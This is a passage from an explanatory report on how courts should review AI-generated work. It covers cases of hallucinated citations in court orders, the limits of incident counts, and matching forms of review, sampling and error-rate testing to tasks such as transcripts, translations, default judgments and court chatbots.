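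Five weeks after the Payne decision, Georgia's Court of Appeals dealt with a third such order, written by a plaintiffs' attorney. According to EDRM's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026), the order misquoted cases, relied on at least one invented case and omitted binding Georgia precedent. The appeals judges regretted that the trial court had noticed none of this. Checking the order's citations would not have revealed the missing precedent.

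In a California dispute between former domestic partners, an order with invented citations was upheld on appeal. One partner, Munoz, had found an invented case in a Reddit article that a friend sent her, and it went into her declaration to the court. The other partner's lawyer then included fake citations in a proposed order, which the judge signed. On appeal, Munoz's lawyer cited the invented case again. She said she had assumed the court had already vetted the citations in its official record (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

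The partner who lost at trial appealed, but the court held that he had forfeited the argument about the citations by not objecting earlier. AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* points out that his own lawyer had drafted the order, which also hurt his position. In appeal statistics, this case would count as upheld. It also shows how an error can gain credibility as it moves through a court, because a judge's signature on an order gives the next reader more reason to trust its citations without looking them up.

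| Decision | Who should have checked | What went wrong | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorMedix opinion, New Jersey | Law clerks and the judge | Someone posted an early draft before review | Defendants' lawyers, within 22 days |
| Restraining order, Mississippi | Law clerks and the judge | Someone posted an early draft before review | Defendants, within three days |
| *Shahid*, Georgia | Husband's lawyer, then the trial judge | The judge issued an order that the lawyer apparently wrote | The wife, on appeal |
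| *Payne*, Georgia | The prosecutor, then the trial judge | The prosecutor checked no AI citations and the judge did not catch them | The state Supreme Court, about six months later |

In three of the four cases, the opposing side found the errors. Those parties had a published order to examine, and they had either lawyers or a strong reason to look for mistakes. A debtor who never responded to the lawsuit is unlikely to check an order for errors, and litigants can't see most of the entries that a clerk approves.

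### A written policy that a partner ignored

Opposing lawyers don't always notice errors either. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, lawyers on both sides filed invented citations. The judge or the judge's staff tried to find the cases and couldn't. According to the June 2026 sanctions order, the lawyers learned of the problem only when the court ordered them to explain it. The case is about lawyers' filings, but the safeguards that failed resemble those that courts give their own staff.

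Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, was a partner in a Texas firm. When the firm bought an AI research tool in 2025, it adopted a policy that required attorneys to verify the output independently. Williams had also attended several training courses that covered AI. She still put four invented cases into two filings without checking any of them. She first told the court that the tool was built for the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi, and then changed her account.

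A second lawyer should have provided another check. Lawyers from outside Mississippi need a local colleague who shares responsibility for the case. Williams's local colleague, Mark McClinton, had let her add his signature to earlier filings he had not read, and she added it again. He acknowledged that he should have reviewed the filings when he received the automatic notices. For the opposing party, Kathleen Wilson used AI to write a brief that cited two invented cases. Her local colleague, Shauncey Ridgeway, discussed the drafts with her but did not look up the citations. Ridgeway did not use AI herself, and her firm also had an AI policy.

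Two people signed each filing, but nobody had checked the cases. The same can happen when a judge and a law clerk each assume the other has read the authorities. Wingate's new rule requires a second law clerk to review each draft, but it will work only if that clerk looks up the cases instead of trusting the first clerk.

The judge, Sharion Aycock, fined each of the four lawyers between $1,000 and $3,500 and removed them from the case. She barred Williams and Wilson from appearing in her district for two years. It is uncertain whether penalties make people check. Wilson apologized at a hearing in January 2026 but two months later filed more invented authorities in a bankruptcy court in Louisiana.

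*Withers* shows that a policy, training and a second signature can all be in place while nobody compares a citation with a database. It doesn't show that written policies don't work. Court records don't include invented cases that lawyers remove before filing, so nobody knows how many other lawyers at Williams's firm followed the policy and removed one. A court that wants to know whether its staff check citations has to look for evidence of checking, such as the printed cases that Wingate now requires.

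### Why case reports can't give an error rate

These cases can reveal weak points in a process, but they can't show how often review fails, because nobody counted the reviewed AI-assisted documents or the undiscovered errors. Suppose Court A issues 1,000 AI-assisted orders in a year, and 10 still contain a serious error after review. Court B issues 10,000, and 500 still do. If the parties in each court discover five of these errors, both courts would report five incidents, although an order from Court B is five times as likely to contain a serious error.

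*Flow-by-Flow* describes how institutions that must review large amounts of AI output respond only to the errors they detect, while the number of undetected errors can grow with the volume. In the example, Court A would have five undiscovered errors and Court B would have 495, but judges in both courts would have equal reason to feel reassured or alarmed.

Larger collections of incidents have the same limit. Williams cites a database of more than 2,290 cases of AI hallucination in legal proceedings. The total could rise because people make more mistakes, more people use AI, or judges and opponents have started to look up citations. Georgia's three orders within a year may partly reflect the publicity that followed the first.

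Discovered errors are also unlikely to be typical. Invented cases dominate the reports because anyone with access to a legal database can show in minutes that a case doesn't exist. A summary that overstates a witness's certainty, or a research memo that omits a controlling precedent, takes far longer to expose and is less newsworthy. Errors in public orders are also easier to discover than errors in internal records. A court that planned its review around published incidents would check that citations exist but might check little else.

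To estimate how often errors survive, a court would have to select documents without knowing whether anyone had complained about them, as the researchers did in the Los Angeles audit of default judgments. It could draw 300 signed orders at random, including those that lawyers drafted, and have a librarian look up every citation and compare every quotation with its source. If the librarian found bad citations in six orders, the court would estimate that 2 percent of its orders contain them, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 4 percent. Someone else would need much longer to find the precedents that the orders should have cited, so the court might check only 50 orders for missing precedents.

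## Which form of review suits which court task

Few courts have audited their AI output in this way, so most have to choose a form of review before they have good figures. A court can start by asking five questions about each task:

1. How much harm does an error do if nobody catches it?
2. Can the court undo that harm?
3. Who else would notice the error, and how soon?
4. How long does it take to check an output against its source?
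5. Has the court measured the error rate on this task, with the tool it uses now?

A court should use its answers about harm to decide how much staff time it is willing to spend to prevent one error, then compare that with the time checking would actually take. If each check takes time *t*, clerks spend an average of *t*/(*pc*) for each document they correct, where *p* is the error rate and *c* is the catch rate. In the invented office, that is 5.6 hours. If the error rate fell to 0.5 percent and the catch rate stayed the same, it would be 22 hours. Spending 22 hours to fix a misspelled street on an internal list is far too much, but many judges would accept it to stop a family from losing its home by mistake. A court that hasn't measured its error rate can't do this calculation, so it should start with full review.

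The questions apply to each use of a tool, because the same software can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Thomson Reuters makes this point about the risk levels it helped NCSC write. The table applies the questions to seven tasks.

| Task | Form of review | Compared with the NCSC level |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Check every entry that goes on a notice or sets a deadline; sample the rest | Stricter than minimal risk for those entries |
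| Transcripts | Full review against the audio for the official record; check passages as needed in a search aid | Same for the record, lighter for the search aid |
| Translated notices | Full review of each new text by someone who reads both languages; sample the filled-in copies | Lighter for the copies |
| Summaries for judges | Full review if anyone will rely on the summary in place of the document | Same, though another NCSC page calls summaries low-risk |
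| Routine orders | Full review | Same |
| Default judgment review | A person decides every case; someone re-examines a random sample | Same, with an added audit |
| Public chatbots | Testing before launch, sampling afterwards | Lighter than the general rule for moderate and high risk |

### Filing data and transcripts

A wrong document code may waste a few minutes of a clerk's time, but a wrong address on a hearing notice can lead to a tenant losing their home, and the tenant can't report a notice that never arrived. The same software may extract both from the same page, so a court should choose the form of review separately for each type of entry. Suppose a clerk needs 20 seconds to compare the address and hearing date with the page. Checking these on all 10,000 documents would take the invented office about 56 hours a month, compared with 667 hours for reading every document in full. The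 office could then spot-check the remaining entries. The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts rates data retrieval as minimal risk only when it is for internal use. In this example, a document code that only clerks use could count as internal, unlike an address used to send a hearing notice.

For transcripts, the right review depends on how people use the text. Ireland's Courts Service tested a €170,000 system that helps judges and staff find passages in long recordings. According to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026), people checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors. The service reported a word error rate of 2.2 percent. Dividing the two totals gives slightly less than 2 percent, so the service may have averaged the rates of separate recordings. Poor audio caused more trouble than regional accents.

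At 150 words a minute, a five-hour sitting contains 45,000 words, so a 2.2 percent error rate means about 990 errors. That is tolerable in a search aid, because a judge who finds the right passage can listen to it, and the service tells users not to rely on the text until they have checked it against the audio. Having a supervisor check a sample of the transcripts is enough for this use, although the consortium asks for a human in the loop whenever AI transcribes a recording.

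An official transcript needs a full check. Contracts for England's Crown Court require 99.5 percent accuracy, according to Speechmatics, a company that sells speech recognition. That standard would allow about 225 errors in the same sitting. Speechmatics also reports that California's licensing exam for court reporters requires 97.5 percent accuracy at 200 words a minute. A newly licensed reporter might therefore make about as many errors at full speed as the Irish system, but has to correct the text before it becomes the legal record. A draft bill from Minnesota's Legislative Coordinating Commission would similarly require a qualified reporter, transcriber or other authorized person to review, verify and certify AI records.

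A court can correct a transcript only while it still has the recording. ABA Journal describes a North Carolina case in which the equipment failed and the reporter could not produce a full transcript. Crucial parts of the victim's testimony were missing, and the appeals court ordered a new trial.

Full review keeps transcripts expensive. Victims in England and Wales have paid hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds for a transcript, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts*. A court could offer victims a cheap transcript marked as unchecked and check it against the audio only if someone wants to use it in a case.

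### Translations, summaries and routine orders

Errors in a translated notice are unusually hard to catch. If the notice is translated from English into Vietnamese, for example, the clerk who sends it may not read Vietnamese and the person who receives it may not read English. Only someone who knows both languages can check it. The Kerala High Court in India allows its district courts to use AI for translation provided the translations are verified, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

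Full review is practical for most notices because they repeat a standard text. A qualified translator can check the Vietnamese template once, and ordinary software can then insert the name, date and courtroom without a language model. Staff can sample the finished copies because the translated wording, which is the hard part to check, stays the same. If AI translates a new letter, a translator has to read the whole letter. Software should also compare the numbers in the original and the translation, since professional translators missed more than half of the planted number errors when they worked without highlights.

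The National Center for State Courts' *Guidance for implementing AI in courts* suggests summarizing documents as a low-risk way to start, but the consortium rates research tools that generate case summaries as moderate risk. Both ratings can be right, depending on whether the judge also reads the document. Practice Source's *The Pragmatic Court, Part 2* tells courts to read the source and treat the summary as a convenience, in which case the judge's own reading is the check. If a judge with 40 motions to decide will read only the summaries, someone else has to compare each one with its motion, because checking only a sample would leave most of the 40 rulings based on unchecked summaries.

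Routine orders differ in how much checking they need. An order that postpones a hearing may contain only a case number, two names and a new date, and a judge can check it in half a minute. An order that dismisses a claim for lateness may cite a statute and two cases, and someone has to look up all three. The consortium rates drafts of routine orders and notices as moderate to high risk and requires a person to review them. For orders, this seems right even when errors are rare, because an order takes effect against someone who may have no lawyer to notice a mistake. The court should also record who compared the date or looked up the cases.

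### Default judgments

Default judgment review calls for a person to decide every case, because a wrong judgment can lead to wage garnishment and the debtor is usually absent. The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts rates decision-support tools as high risk, which leads to the same conclusion. But the Los Angeles court already had a person review every file, and serious defects still got through. The court therefore also needs someone to slowly re-examine a random sample of granted judgments each month.

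Attorneys should reserve some of their four minutes for the requirements that the AI assistant marks "Satisfied", especially on who owns the debt, where students with the assistant still missed three of the six defects. A debtor harmed by a wrong "Satisfied" probably won't notice and object, whereas a company whose valid request is wrongly refused will. Attorneys will be tempted to concentrate on the "Not Satisfied" answers, which Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant to flag for verification.

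Worledge and colleagues suggest that a similar assistant could help with eviction defaults, in which staff compare leases and rent ledgers with the amount a landlord claims. A court would have to measure the assistant's error rate separately on those files. A family that has moved out can't recover its home as easily as a debtor can recover money.

### Why staff can only test and sample a live chatbot

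A court chatbot answers questions within seconds. If a clerk had to approve each answer first, people would wait much longer. At two minutes an answer, 3,000 questions a month would take 100 hours to review, and many would arrive at night. Staff therefore can't review answers before litigants use them, but they can test the chatbot before launch and read a sample of its conversations afterwards. These checks involve less oversight than the human in the loop that the consortium generally requires for such tools.

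The National Center for State Courts' training session *Responsible by design* recommends testing AI tools before and after launch. It proposes setting an acceptable error rate based on the use, the audience, the risk of harm and how often people make the same mistakes. A court could measure how often people make them by having its help-desk staff answer a chatbot's test questions without preparation.

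Courts shouldn't count on users to catch the remaining errors. *Credible, Not Always Correct*, a 2026 study of 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems, found that a minority described checking the advice, some by asking a second AI system. Others may have checked without saying so.

Staff should read more of the chatbot's conversations about deadlines and evictions than of those about parking. They should do so within a day or two, while a litigant who left contact details can still act on a correction. If a correction within that time could not undo the harm from a wrong answer, the chatbot should refer the question to a person.

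### Decisions that review can't make acceptable

The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts rejects automated decisions on matters such as incarceration, housing and family relations "even if humans are in the loop". The Kerala High Court goes further and bars generative tools from all decision-making and legal reasoning in its district courts.

For some of these decisions, the reviewer has nothing to check against. If software rates a witness as 70 percent credible, nothing in the file shows whether the rating should have been 40. Nobody can measure an error rate or plant an error to test the reviewer, so full review means only that a judge reads the number and reacts to it. The number may then influence the judge's impression of the witness, as wrong suggestions influenced even very experienced radiologists.

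This argument is weaker for decisions that mostly involve checking documents. The Los Angeles assistant was almost as accurate alone as the students who used it, and a future version might be more accurate than any reviewer given four minutes. The case against letting it grant judgments would then rest on accountability. A person who loses wages or liberty can reasonably expect a decision from an official who can give reasons and answer for them. Reducing errors doesn't provide that accountability, so whether to give it up is a political choice as much as a technical one.

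The consortium allows judges to use tools that predict reoffending when they decide on pretrial release, but it forbids software from deciding on incarceration. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a judge who follows the prediction every time is in effect letting the software decide. A court should at least count how often its judges depart from the tool's predictions, although frequent agreement could also mean that the tool is good.

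### Starting with full review and cutting back

A court can change its form of review as it learns more. The Michigan Judicial Council's *Generative AI and the Courts Workgroup Report and Recommendations* (2024) proposes running pilots in a controlled setting, then gathering repeated feedback from users, then expanding to areas chosen based on the pilots. The Texas court that automated its filing review began with one type of case. Palm Beach County began with high-volume, simple filings and added case types as it succeeded, according to Sal.

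The court should decide in advance what result would justify switching from full reading to sampling. Suppose the invented office will switch if the error rate is below 1 percent. Clerks read the first 2,000 documents in full and catch six errors. Tests with planted errors have shown that they catch 60 percent of errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, they would catch 12 on average, and six or fewer less than 5 percent of the time, so the office can reasonably start sampling. If they catch nine instead, the office should keep reading every document, because a true rate of 1 percent would produce nine or fewer catches about a quarter of the time.

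A court should not reduce review merely because staff are making fewer corrections. Williams warns that a high acceptance rate may reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. The court can test which it is by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

The office should return to full review when the vendor changes the model, when a new form or case type arrives, or when a sample contains more errors than a limit set beforehand. Vendors may not announce every change, so the office also needs its own way to detect them. It could keep 200 old documents with known answers, have the software process them again every night, and have another program compare the results with those answers. At an error rate of 2 percent, the software would get about four documents wrong, and at 6 percent about 12. This test takes almost no staff time. The consortium advises changing test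 material regularly so that vendors can't prepare their products for it, so the office should replace some of the documents each month.

Williams cites a proposal to rerun a shared benchmark every quarter. Quarterly testing may suit product comparisons, but it is too slow to protect litigants. If the hypothetical office's error rate tripled just after one test, its software would produce about 1,200 extra faulty documents before the next.

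Returning to full review also requires staff. The hypothetical office's reading would rise from 33 hours a month to 667. If it had already reassigned the clerks who used to do this reading, it could limit full review to the affected type of document, or switch the software off for that type and enter those documents by hand. A court that can do none of these has no real fallback, even if its policy includes one.

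### Measures that might raise the catch rate

Quotations linked to the source have the most encouraging results. In the Los Angeles trial, students with the assistant made 47 to 62 percent fewer errors on three requirements that involved searching the file for a date, a balance or an address. They made only 5 percent fewer errors on whether the request matched the complaint, which involves little searching. But no group had AI recommendations without quotations, so the benefit may have come from the recommendations themselves.

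Links also did little to protect physicians when a real source seemed to support a wrong answer. Software could reduce this risk by showing evidence that conflicts with its answer. If the assistant cites a last payment in December 2022, for example, it could also list every other payment date in the file.

Another proposal is for reviewers to form a view before they see the AI's work. In *The Order of Work*, Schlegel describes a court system that would first run mechanical checks on deadlines, page limits and citations. It would then keep its generative tools locked until a law clerk or staff member confirmed that they had considered the pleadings and completed an initial analysis. Drafting tools would stay locked until the judge had set a direction.

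No trial has tested this design in a court, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians answered each question alone first, but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the assistant was wrong. They might have done worse if they had seen its answer first, but the trial had no group that did. A confirmation button is easy to click without thinking. Two written sentences on the likely outcome would be harder to fake and would let the judge see later whether the draft changed the clerk's mind.

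A supervisor can use planted errors to measure the catch rate, and they might also raise it by making errors seem more common. The signal detection model gives a rough estimate of this effect. In the invented office, 200 of 10,000 documents are faulty, and the model put the clerks' best catch rate at 55 percent. If a supervisor planted about 320 more faulty documents, one document in 20 would be faulty. Clerks who adjusted to this would catch about 73 percent, or 37 more real errors a month, but they would also wrongly object to about 600 more sound documents.

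Whether clerks would adjust is unknown. In the survey of Indian law students, those who had encountered invented citations reported more checking, but this doesn't show whether clerks would adjust. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to substitute for practice. In the same survey, John and colleagues found that 81.6 percent of students knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt-of-court proceedings, and that 71.1 percent had no formal training in the ethical use of AI. They recommend training that deliberately exposes students to faulty research.

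The evidence for workload limits is mixed. Students in Los Angeles, who had up to ten minutes per file, rejected far more of the seriously defective requests than the court's attorneys, who had four. But the students also had a checklist, which may explain some of the difference. Time pressure did not make medical experts more likely to abandon a correct judgment about tumor cells. A limit is easiest to defend when a task can't be done properly in less than a certain time. If a clerk returns the transcript of a five-hour recording after one hour, the supervisor knows that the clerk didn't listen to it all.

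A second AI system can check every document without tiring. In the test of altered legal briefs, GPT-5 found 84 percent of the errors, but most of its warnings were false. The share of false warnings would be even larger where errors are rarer. A checker built on the same model may also repeat the first system's mistakes, so a court should measure how many errors the two systems share before treating them as independent.

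Ordinary programs work better when the law supplies an exact rule. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a language model draft the legal analysis and that a formal checker, which applies rules the way a proof checker does, reject any part that fails. It gives calculating a deadline as an example of a task the checker could guarantee. The system would mark where it had exercised judgment so that a person could examine those points. The guarantee covers the calculation but not the facts that go into it. If the software misreads the date on which a tenant received the papers, the deadline will be wrong even if the checker applies the rule correctly.

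### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Carefully reviewing AI output may take as much time as using AI saves. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, described a dilemma for lawyers, who could either verify every proposition and citation by hand and lose the efficiency, or rely on a tool without knowing its risks and neglect their duties. Yuvaraj (2025) named this problem in *The Verification-Value Paradox*. Because lawyers have a paramount duty not to mislead a court and AI has no reliable connection to reality, any gain in efficiency brings a matching need to verify by hand, which often leaves the net value negligible.

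The argument is mostly about what lawyers' duties require and does not rest on measurements of how long people take to do tasks. Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis in the commentary *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). The paper's conclusion is more confident. According to Above the Law, it describes the value of AI to legal practice as "grossly overestimated".

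Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the paper it discusses has no data showing that AI research takes longer to verify than other research. It argues that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues, who also make mistakes, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. A reader with more than 30 years in practice replied that invented cases create a new kind of work, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case before concluding that it doesn't exist, a problem textbooks rarely cause. The reader added that verification has to cover what the AI left out.

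Both sides have a point, because the answer depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. The time saved on a document is the time the work takes without AI, minus the time spent prompting, checking and correcting. If a clerk needs 60 seconds to find and type an address and a hearing date, and 20 seconds to check them, checking all 10,000 documents in full still saves the hypothetical office about 111 hours a month, less the time spent on corrections. Legal research can be different. Suppose a law clerk needs five hours to research a question, and the AI produces a memo in minutes. Looking up the memo's ten cases takes two hours, and searching for cases it missed takes another three because the clerk has to redo most of the research, so using the AI saves no time.

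The experiments fit this pattern. In Los Angeles, students with the assistant saved 30 to 34 percent of their time on the three requirements where they had to find a date, a balance or an address. They saved 18 percent on the chain of title, which takes several steps of reasoning, but that saving could have been due to chance. Worledge and colleagues suggest that developers look for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. The Colorado adjudicators saved almost no time by editing AI drafts, and some of the judges NCSC interviewed gave up AI legal research because it saved them little time too.

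The paradox therefore describes legal research well but data entry poorly. A court can also split a task, an option Williams lists for lawyers who find verification burdensome. An AI tool could build a timeline from the exhibits, with a page reference for each date, while the law clerk researches the law. A court could also spend all of the Los Angeles time saving on longer reviews. It would then process no more files, but it might issue fewer wrong judgments.

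### Litigants whose documents nobody reads

Spot-checking avoids most of the work of verification by leaving most documents unread. A litigant whose hearing date is wrong can fairly complain that the court never checked it. A clerk who types in a form may also notice things that no data field captures, such as a margin note asking for an interpreter.

Full review can also harm litigants if the court can't staff it. Suppose the invented office has clerks for only half of the 667 hours it needs. The backlog grows by 5,000 documents a month, and after three months a new filing waits three months for review. A parent who needs a custody order may prefer a small risk of error to that delay. Some courts already have backlogs on this scale. Stuttgart's Higher Regional Court in Germany introduced an AI assistant to deal with more than 10,000 waiting cases, and its processing time fell by more than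 half, according to the National Law Review. That figure doesn't show whether the decisions were as accurate as before.

AI's error rate should be compared with that of the people who do the work now, but few courts know that rate. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that AI is spreading through the justice system in England and Wales much faster than independent evidence about its effects on the public. A court that wants to replace typing with software should first check a sample of its clerks' entries for errors.

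Software that makes fewer errors overall may still make more of them for some people. Suppose the invented office's clerks make errors in 3 percent of the documents they type, whether the filing is handwritten or printed. That is 300 faulty documents a month, 30 of them from handwritten filings. The software with a 5 percent spot-check leaves only 194, but nearly 150 of those are from handwritten filings, because the software is less accurate on handwriting. People who file by hand, who often have no lawyer, would face about five times as many errors as before.

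Reading every handwritten filing after the software has processed it would reduce the errors in these filings to 60, still twice as many as when clerks typed them. The office would do better to have clerks type handwritten filings as before.
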